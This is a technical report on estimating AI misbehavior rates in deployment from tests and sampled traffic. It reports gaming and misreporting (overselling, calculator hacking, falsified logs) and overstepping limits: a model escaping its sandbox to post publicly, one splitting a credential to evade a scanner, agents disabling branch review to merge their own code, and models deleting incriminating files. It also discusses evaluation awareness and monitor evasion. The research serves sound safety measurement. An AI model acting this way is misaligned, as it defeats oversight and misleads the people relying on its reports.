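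The people who write about misbehavior may be unusual users. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that the way he uses AI probably makes misalignment more common and more visible. He often gives agents tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and lets them run for a long time without supervision. Such reports describe some real use, but a developer whose customers mostly ask for short edits should expect a lower rate.

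### Long agent runs

An agent can take hundreds of steps to complete one request, and any of them may meet a trigger. If each step has an independent chance $h$ of doing so, a run of $n$ steps meets at least one trigger with probability

$$1 - (1 - h)^n.$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of containing a trigger, a 5-step run has a 0.5% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-step run has a 26% chance.

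Runs of this length are not unusual. Baumann and colleagues counted about 110 tool calls per coding session on average. Lengths vary widely. The median turn in Claude Code takes about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more.

A failure rate per request doesn't show how risk varies with length, because it counts a request that takes 300 steps the same as one that takes 5. Suppose 99 requests in 100 take 5 steps and the other takes 300. Each step has a 0.1% chance of containing a trigger, and the model misbehaves in response to 20% of triggers. It then misbehaves at least once in 0.1% of short requests, 5.8% of long ones, and 0.16% overall. If long requests grow from 1% of traffic to 10%, the overall rate rises to about 0.67%, more than four times as high, although the model is no more likely to misbehave at any step. Evaluators should therefore report separate rates for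 short and long requests, or a rate per step along with the distribution of request lengths.

The formula overstates how many runs include a trigger when triggers cluster. Suppose a tool is broken at 0.1% of steps and each breakage lasts ten steps. A new breakage then begins at only about one step in 10,000, so a 300-step run includes one about 3% of the time, not the 26% the formula gives. The evaluator needs to count how often breakages begin as well as how many steps they affect.

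The conditional rate may also rise as a run goes on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It also describes an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, whose failures existing tests had missed. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they hit such limits, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted to the public site. A ten-minute test would have ended before the model found that weakness.

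Grading each step separately can miss such failures too. In another case, a scanner blocked the same model because its code contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the code ran. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. It concludes that tests should reflect the mix and length of runs in deployment.

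### Calculator hacking, a failure set off by routine use

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, repeatedly used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. No test at the time targeted this behavior, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study of GPT-5-series models, and that it was the only new kind of misalignment the company identified in the ChatGPT traffic it analyzed.

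Routine use triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later took a random sample of people's conversations with GPT-5 and used GPT-5.1 to write the next reply in each. Calculator hacking was common enough in the new replies that their automated audit would have found it before release. People had already been sending suitable requests to GPT-5, but those requests became triggers only once GPT-5.1 responded to them with calculator hacking.

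A survey of known triggers could not have counted the contexts that led to calculator hacking. The Challenging Prompts and the deception tests both targeted failures that OpenAI already knew about. In the two-stratum formula, calculator hacking was part of the ordinary failure rate $r_O$, which evaluators are most tempted to set to zero. The prevalence of all known triggers is therefore only a lower bound on the share of traffic in which a new model is likely to misbehave.

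OpenAI has since added calculator hacking to its tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes a measure called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", though GPT-5.4's rate after release was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues call this one case limited evidence that their audit can find new failures, because calculator hacking was relatively common. Routine requests may set off rarer failures that nobody has noticed.

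### Two sets of real sessions with very different rates

Sampling real use avoids guesswork about triggers, but the result depends on whose use is sampled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by Transluce in August 2026, examined 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own internal work for two behaviors. In *monitor evasion*, an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. For example, one agent removed the review requirement from a project's main branch, merged its own code, and then restored the requirement. In *overselling*, an agent tells the user that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports.

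Claude Fable drafted detailed grading instructions from a short description of each behavior and some annotated sessions, and the researchers rewrote them where necessary. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and revised the instructions again. Claude Opus 5 then graded the sessions, with GPT-5.6 Sol challenging any flagged as severe. A case counted as severe if the misbehavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

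| Share of sessions with a severe case | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of around 2% for each behavior in Transluce's summary applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sets of sessions, the rate is about 1.1% for each, which doesn't describe either group of users. The gap between the two sets is too large to be due to chance. In the other set, the rate rounds to 0.0% of 3,671 sessions, which means at most one severe case, and so few would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 0.15%.

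The gap between the SWE-chat rate and the rate in Transluce's own sessions could come from the contexts, the agents or both. Transluce notes that many coding sessions require no review, so agents in those sessions have no review to evade. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit code-review rules. Many severe cases also involved the same set of instructions, which told the agent to coordinate other agents and not to write code itself. Without that user, the SWE-chat rate would be roughly 1%, still far above the rate in Transluce's own sessions.

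If a quarter of SWE-chat sessions had a review rule that applied to the agent's work, the 1.9% overall rate would mean a rate of 7.6% in those sessions. The same agent would have a rate of zero in a company with no such rules, but that wouldn't show that it behaved better there. Transluce could help separate differences in opportunity from differences in behavior by publishing how many sessions in each set had a review to evade. Its grading instructions already require the judge to list the checks that apply.

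Both populations are natural, so neither rate is *the* real-world rate of severe monitor evasion. A bank that wants to predict what its own developers will encounter would do better to estimate the rate in sessions with review rules like its own, and multiply it by how often its developers work under such rules, than to use either figure or a value between them. Anyone who publishes a rate should state the population as well as the unit.

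The severe rates may also be too low, since the judge had to treat unclear severity as not severe. Transluce found it hard to catch an agent that misled the user by omission, because the judge had to check the whole session for what was missing. On the other hand, some users seemed to accept the evasion. One kept asking for more changes after the agent had repeatedly overridden a branch's protection.

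Transluce reports results for each model but warns against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Suppose two models each evade review in 8% of sessions that have review rules and never in other sessions. If such rules apply in 25% of one model's sessions and 5% of the other's, their measured rates will be 2% and 0.4%. The first model would look five times as bad, even though both behave the same way. Transluce says a fair comparison would require replaying the same tasks with each model.

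### Changes in traffic over time

The mix of contexts changes even within one population. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% in the April version to 69% in September, as people using other agents joined. If agents misbehaved in 3% of the sessions in which they write nearly all the code and in 1% of the others, an increase in the first group's share from 20% to 50% would raise the overall rate from 1.4% to 2.0% without any change in the agents.

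Williams and colleagues list several causes of such shifts, including new applications, new third-party tools, world events, the seasons and changes to privacy settings. A new tool introduces new ways of failing. Privacy settings affect which conversations a developer may sample, so changing them can change the measured prevalence even if people use the model exactly as before.

The release of a new model can itself change traffic. If it can handle harder tasks, people will probably give it harder tasks, so the share of requests beyond its abilities may not fall much. They may also let it run for longer, which exposes it to more triggers per request. An evaluator who measures how common triggering contexts are in the old model's traffic will miss both effects.

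Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehavior rates varied from week to week within a deployment, while the model stayed the same, with how much they changed from one release to the next. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between releases were larger, so the biggest changes came with new models. For many behaviors, the week in which a developer samples its traffic may therefore matter as much as which of two successive models is running.

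Changes in what users ask are only one possible explanation for the variation. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and made other adjustments during these deployments, and some of the variation may be chance. The study used about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5's deployment of nearly 14 weeks, or about 15,000 a week if they were spread evenly. At that rate, a behavior as rare as GPT-5's self-harm violations (5.6 per 100,000 replies) would appear less than once a week on average, so one week with no cases and another with two would look like a dramatic change. Chance is a much smaller problem for common behaviors. GPT-5.2 made up facts in about 268 of every 100,000 replies, or roughly 73 times in a typical week's sample, and random error would usually change that count by only about 12%.

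A cleaner comparison holds the model fixed and changes only the conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic and from its own. Across 20 categories of misbehavior, the two estimates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. This indicates roughly how much a change of traffic can matter from one release to the next, but it comes from one pair of chat models. The authors warn that it doesn't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do.

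The most recent traffic is probably the best to sample, although a longer window would cover more seasonal changes. An evaluator with several months of logs can also calculate the trigger's prevalence for each week, and use the range across well-measured weeks when converting test results into an estimate of misbehavior in real use. If a trigger's share of traffic has varied between 0.05% and 0.2% since the last release, an average of 0.1% is too precise a forecast for the next release.

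## When the same request gives a different rate in testing and in use

All the methods so far assume that a model misbehaves as often on a request in a test as on the same request from a user. Write $r_{\text{test}}(c)$ for the conditional rate in the test and $r_{\text{use}}(c)$ for the conditional rate in use. With perfect weights and unlimited prompts, the weighted estimate approaches $\sum_c p(c)\, r_{\text{test}}(c)$, which differs from the deployment rate by

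$$\sum_c p(c)\,\big[r_{\text{test}}(c) - r_{\text{use}}(c)\big].$$

The traffic shares $p(c)$ used as weights are already correct here, so measuring traffic more accurately can't shrink the difference. An evaluator could remove it by multiplying each weight by $r_{\text{use}}(c)/r_{\text{test}}(c)$, but that requires knowing $r_{\text{use}}(c)$, which the test was supposed to estimate. If the model never fails in the test, no weights can correct the estimate, because any weight times zero is zero.

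The search assistant from the start of the report makes up results 10% of the time when its tool is broken (1% of traffic) and 0.1% of the time otherwise, so its deployment rate is about 0.2%. Suppose that in tests it makes up results only 2% of the time when the tool is broken. The weighted estimate is then about 0.12%, and more test prompts only narrow the confidence interval around that figure. If its rate on ordinary requests is also five times lower in tests, the estimate is 0.04%.

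### Three measures of evaluation awareness

One reason for such a gap is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

- **Detection.** This is the test described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real use.
- **Verbalized awareness.** A monitor checked the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.
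- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how a grader will score the answer.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | at least 98.9% | 5.38% |
| Verbalized awareness | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

When GPT-5.2 answered real conversations again, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates. Many of the false alarms in production came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

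Detection shows what a model can work out when someone asks, which may be more than it considers while doing a task. The other two measures come closer to what it considers, but they count only what it writes down. None of the three gives the change in the misbehavior rate that the formula requires.

More reasoning about oversight, or metagaming, can go along with more misbehavior. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares a late stage of o3's capability training with the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where the model learns that a high score will make it lose some of its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Safety training also changed other things between the two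 stages, so these figures don't show that metagaming caused the misbehavior.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test may not fix the problem, because the model could have recognized the test without saying so in many of the runs that remain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an experiment on six open models. A simple classifier was trained on internal activations to separate test prompts from real ones, and its scores were compared with what the models wrote. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness in the text.

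### Why the bias can run either way

A model that infers someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, which makes the test rate too low. A model that infers nothing in the scenario is real may treat misbehavior as harmless, which makes the test rate too high. A model can also recognize a test correctly but misjudge what it rewards, for example by inferring that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

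The first two effects can occur in the same test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated security challenges that the UK AI Security Institute used to see whether models would attack outsiders. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more often than it would on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often than the older Mythos 5, or not at all, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment.

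Attacks by a model that believed its target was simulated can still help estimate the deployment rate, because a model can hold that belief about a real target. The institute ran this study because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person's software project during an earlier evaluation while asserting that the person was simulated. If a model makes the same mistake in use, the resulting misbehavior counts toward the deployment rate.

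### Changing only the appearance of a test

The most direct way to measure the effect of appearance is to keep the task the same and change how much it looks like a test. Xiong and colleagues tried this with their 371 role-play scenarios. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each one seven times as a casual paragraph, and a classifier trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B picked the version that looked most like real use. The rate of deceptive responses fell by 23 to 39 percentage points in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, it fell by only 2.7 points, which could be chance.

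The test-like wording gave a higher rate of deception on these scenarios. But the average drop of 25 points can't be used as a correction, partly because some rewrites changed the task. Also, only 26.4% of the final prompts scored above the classifier's threshold for real use, up from 14.8% of the originals, so most still looked like tests. The drop was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activations had guided the choice of rewrites.

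*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior, and left the prompt otherwise unchanged. The added sentence greatly reduced biased answers in almost every model tested, the opposite direction from the role-play result. But it may also have acted as a hint to be careful. A model that only suspects it is being tested gets no such hint, so its behavior may change less.

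Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models and found that the bias was again in the opposite direction. Presenting harmful requests as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 comparisons between framings were statistically significant, and compliance rose by as much as 30 points. If the threshold was the usual 5% with no correction for multiple comparisons, chance alone would produce about seven significant results.

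Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't reliably lead it to rule out a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this in their system prompts still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were in an evaluation.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can also change the model's internal activations rather than the prompt. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic chose 14 directions in activation space that seemed related to evaluation awareness, such as one for fake or suspicious content and one for the difference between a test and a conversation. It then suppressed one direction at a time while the model worked through 100 scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

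Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 said in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the directions made it mention tests less often. The misbehavior rate rose to 1–5% for many directions, stayed at zero for others, and reached 8–9% at most. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misbehavior, so the increase wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model. Claude Sonnet 4, without suppression, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

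Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested had different effects on different tests. On 50 research-sabotage scenarios, the model mentioned testing every time, and suppression raised misbehavior from zero to one or a few cases. On a test about financial crimes, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and misbehavior stayed at zero under suppression. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behavior.

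The 8–9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed these scenarios were real. It is the highest of 14 results, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate the rate. Even taken alone, nine failures in 100 are compatible with a rate from about 4% to 16%. Anthropic also tuned the suppression to have the largest effect it could without making the output incoherent. In one transcript, the model deleted incriminating files without the ethical reasoning that usually comes before such a choice, and Anthropic says the intervention may have degraded its reasoning. The figure could also be too low, since the model may still have been partly aware that it was being tested.

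Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may also weaken refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The researchers held 5,000 neurons linked to statements about testing at their average values from other parts of the reasoning. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but it also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test without the intervention. The loss of statements about testing explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. Keeping the part of those neurons' output that promotes refusal restored about half of the lost refusals.

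Anthropic considered the same possibility and thought it less likely for Sonnet 4.5, because the directions didn't seem to encode ethics. But the results for QwQ-32B show that an intervention aimed at awareness can remove something else. In some examples in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), the link was reversed, and steering a model toward awareness turned a refusal into compliance.

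Making the test itself more realistic avoids these problems. In its automated audits of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a second model reject messages with obviously unrealistic elements before the tested model saw them. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misaligned behavior by about 5%. Most of the awareness remained, so this small increase may understate the effect of eliminating it.

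### System prompts and earlier turns

A test can also differ from the product in ways unrelated to awareness. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, gave 401 prompts from two benchmarks to models through both a chat product and an API, three times each. With web search off, the chat answers were less accurate than the API answers on both benchmarks. The models also declined to answer at different rates in the chat product and the API.

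The system prompt alone can change the rate a great deal. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that can call tools, the odds of the measured behavior differed by a factor of 11.47 between neutral instructions and instructions that stressed ethics. That is the gap between a rate of 5% and one of about 38%, for example. A developer can remove this source of difference between testing and use by running the test with the production system prompt, and should record the prompt's version because companies change these prompts after release. Outside evaluators often can't see the prompt and have to test through the product itself.

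Earlier turns are harder to match. Evaluators can start from real conversations, but the previous replies usually come from an older model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models can tell better than chance when someone has inserted or edited their earlier replies, partly from cues such as style. In the GPT-5.4 comparison, using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of the model's own had a modest effect. Evaluators who replay only one reply also can't see how the user would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several further turns, but their estimates didn't meaningfully improve.

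### Tools with real state

An agent's next step depends on files, databases and websites that may have changed since the original session. Evaluators can't always reconstruct them, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 internal Codex sessions. They gave the simulator four things to work from:

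- the original session, so that an identical tool call could get an identical result and temporary failures would recur
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

As a check on the result, GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the four aids. When the simulation used all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Rates of misaligned behavior were also similar in simulated and real sessions when the same model produced both.

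This is good evidence for Codex sessions inside OpenAI, where the researchers sampled only sessions for which they had the full code. An agent that depends on a customer's live database would be harder to simulate, and the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.

### Safety filters

Many products have filters that block some responses before users see them, while tests often run the bare model. Järviniemi and colleagues, for instance, turned off the classifiers that would normally block some cyber activity, because they wanted to see everything the models would do. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ and the filter stops a share $b$ of the bad replies, users meet misbehavior at a rate of

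$$r\,(1 - b).$$

If a model fails in 2% of replies, users see failures in 0.2% of replies when the filter stops 90% of the failures, and in 1% when it stops half. The share $b$ of failures that the filter stops has to be estimated in the same kind of context as the failure rate $r$, because a filter that stops nearly all blatant failures in a hard test may miss most of the subtler ones in real use.

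Leaving the filter out can also make the measured rate too low. When Anthropic measured how often Sonnet 4.5 refused harmless requests, it ran the test without safety classifiers and warned that refusal rates in production might differ. A filter that wrongly blocks harmless requests would raise the rate above the 0.02% found in the test. A developer can run the test with the filters on and should report both rates, because the rate with filters describes what users receive and the rate without them describes what the model does.

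### Checking the assumption

An evaluator can test whether conditional rates carry over by running natural and test versions of the same contexts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used this method to study evaluation awareness. They summarized tasks from logs of Claude Code use at their own institute, then reran the tasks in a simulated version of that setting. The models they tested were close to chance at telling the reruns from the real sessions. The most accurate, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But the models could identify the tests when the same environment was used for scenarios about sabotaging safety research.

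The environment looked real, so it was mostly the task that suggested those scenarios were tests. Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task is not a bias if real tasks of that kind would cause the same suspicion. The test becomes biased when the evaluators' version of the task looks more suspicious than the ones users send.

The same design works for misbehavior. With a model already in use, the evaluator needs three rates for one kind of context, such as a failed tool, all from the same grader:

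1. the rate in production logs
2. the rate when the same model answers those logged requests again in the test environment
3. the rate when it answers prompts that evaluators wrote for that kind of context

A gap between the first two rates comes from the environment, and a gap between the last two comes from the prompts. If the rates are 20%, 18% and 6%, the environment is nearly right, but the written prompts understate the problem by a factor of three, and the evaluator should replace them with logged requests. When Williams and colleagues compared the first two rates for GPT-5.4, mismatches in the environment accounted for most of their largest forecasting errors. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used for replays and the software that serves users.

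Such a check is practical only where misbehavior is fairly common. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 graded replies per version, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. An evaluator can therefore check most contexts that trigger misbehavior with few replies, but for ordinary contexts has to rely on matching the test's prompts and environment closely to those in real use.

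A correction worked out on an older model may not hold for the next one. In the simulated security challenges, 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, compared with 89% of GPT-6 Astra's. Before release, an evaluator can compare the new model's rates on logged and written prompts, but has to wait for a limited trial with real users to compare them with its rate in production.

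## Estimating behaviors too rare to show up in a sample of traffic

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1 million. If the evaluator grades all 1 million and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per million, which is thirty times the true rate. Finding about ten failures, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of two, would take a sample of about 100 million.

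Failures this rare can still matter because people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). One dangerous reply in 10 million is 100 dangerous replies in every billion.

### Grading more of the risky conversations

The simplest remedy is to oversample risky conversations and correct for it with the selection probabilities, as in the smaller example earlier. Suppose a log holds 10 million conversations, and a cheap classifier marks 50,000 of them as risky. The evaluator grades all 50,000, along with 50,000 drawn at random from the other 9.95 million, and finds 40 failures among the risky conversations and one among the rest. Each graded conversation from the rest stands for 9,950,000 / 50,000 = 199 conversations, so the estimated number of failures in the log is

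$$40 + 1 \times 199 = 239,$$

or 2.4 per 100,000. Without the correction, the failure rate among graded conversations is 41 per 100,000, about 17 times as high.

One conversation accounts for 199 of the 239 estimated failures. If the model had handled it correctly, the estimate would be 0.4 per 100,000, and with one more failure like it, the estimate would be 4.4. A 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the log could contain from 45 to about 1,150 failures. The evaluator should have several people check that conversation, because wrongly labeling it a failure would add 199 failures to the estimate.

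Oversampling gives the evaluator 41 failures to study, where a uniform sample of 100,000 would give about two. But in this example it makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise, because half the grading went to a group with only a sixth of the failures. The standard error is 2.0 per 100,000, compared with 1.5 for the uniform sample. With the grading split this way, oversampling improves the estimate only if the classifier catches more than about half of all failures. If it caught 90%, the standard error would be less than half that of a uniform sample.

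Classifiers can be that good for some purposes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The system is designed to detect misuse by users rather than misbehavior by the model. A flag for misbehavior that caught 78% of failures would cut the standard error in the example by about a third. The other 22% of failures would be in the unflagged group, so the evaluator would still have to sample there.

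Oversampling also can't find a failure that isn't in the log. A failure that occurs on average once in 10 million conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10 million.

### Searches that find cases without giving a rate

OpenAI says its LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models "to identify high-value data for evaluation". The classifiers are simple models that turn an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text's content, into a probability.

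LASER is a way to find cases. OpenAI's summary mentions no correction for the difference between the data LASER selects and overall traffic, so a failure rate measured on that data shouldn't be read as a deployment rate.

Sheahan's search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse also finds cases without estimating a rate. The search only about doubles the share of conversations with violations, so an evaluator looking for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would still have to read about 5 million to find one.

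### Rare requests and rare replies

A failure can be rare because few requests trigger it, or because the model fails only once in many attempts at the same request. The deployment rate $R$ is the sum of $p(x) f(x)$ over all requests, where $p(x)$ is a request's share of traffic and $f(x)$ is the model's chance of failing on it. If one request in 10 million makes the model fail every time, and no other request does so at all, $R$ is one in 10 million. $R$ is the same if the model fails on every request once in 10 million attempts.

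When the request that triggers a failure is rare, the evaluator has to find it, but a single reply is then enough to reveal the failure. When any request can trigger the failure but the model rarely gives the bad reply, the evaluator may need millions of replies to see it once. An evaluator who has already found a failure can tell which case it is by having the model answer the same request another hundred times.

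Models that seem to refuse a request often have a small chance of complying. Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks for getting around the models' rules. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one reply to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it wrote 10,000 replies to each with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

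The chance of a bad reply also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They then had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4. The estimate for the worst rewording was 19%. So even an exact probability for one wording can be far from the rate of bad replies to people who want the same thing.

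### Searching for rare requests

Research on this problem in language models largely starts with Wu and Hilton. They gave models with at most four layers random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), such as strings of English words. They counted a run as a "failure" if the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. They then tested how well various methods could estimate these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs.

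One group of methods uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target token, guided by how each change to the input would affect the output, and then weights the results by how likely those inputs were in the first place. The alternative, activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations on random inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target token, so it doesn't have to find an input that does. One version splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them to get over 4 billion artificial activations from 65,000 real ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

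Importance sampling fails if its search finds no inputs that produce the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into one of $2^{256}$ possible outputs. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so the method would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But treating the outputs as random gives a probability of about 1 in $2^{256}$.

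*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that search-based estimates also often fall to zero for the rarest tokens in ordinary models. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for this with a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The version of activation extrapolation that recombines parts tends to overestimate instead. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when they penalized both kinds of error about equally, but the recombining version could score better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. An evaluator who wants to rule out a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer the recombining version.

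All these methods need access to the model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's replies. RARETRAP draws a random list of numbers and uses a second model's vocabulary to convert it into a prompt. The target model always picks the most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the prompt.

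RARETRAP then moves toward severe behavior in stages. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the chance that a reply exceeds some extreme length. The model answers a batch of random prompts, and the evaluator keeps the 10% that drew the longest replies. The evaluator then makes small changes to those prompts to produce a new batch whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest reply kept, and again keeps the top 10%. If 30% of the replies in the next batch exceed the extreme length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Each stage needs few replies because the probability being estimated is fairly large.

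Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long replies in ten open models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to repetitive replies in the open models only. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 replies. But length is an unusually convenient measure, because one reply can be closer to the limit than another. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that some failures are yes-or-no, such as whether an agent deleted important data. To use RARETRAP on these, an evaluator would need a score for how close the agent came to failing.

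### Extrapolating from the worst prompts in a sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make predictions from prompts on which the model has not yet failed. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability*, $f(x)$, as the chance that the model misbehaves on one attempt at the prompt. They measure it for a few hundred prompts and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

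Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for large $n$

$$\log(-\log p_n) \approx A - B \log n,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants that the evaluator finds by fitting a line to the top ten prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 is above $10^{-3}$. Multiplying $n$ by ten has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%.

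Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using prompts that another model wrote to request instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some errors must have been much larger. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, chance differences in the sample can change the forecast a lot.

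Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model per prompt. But a real failure can be worded in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted those containing a keyword that indicated failure. The method still worked well, but it needed far more computation.

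The worst prompt's elicitation probability isn't a deployment rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance $C$ of at least one failure in $n$ replies to different prompts, which an evaluator can convert:

$$R \approx \frac{-\ln(1 - C)}{n}.$$

If the forecast is a 50% chance of at least one failure in 500,000 replies, the failure rate is about 1.4 per million. Forecasts of $C$ based on 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 20.

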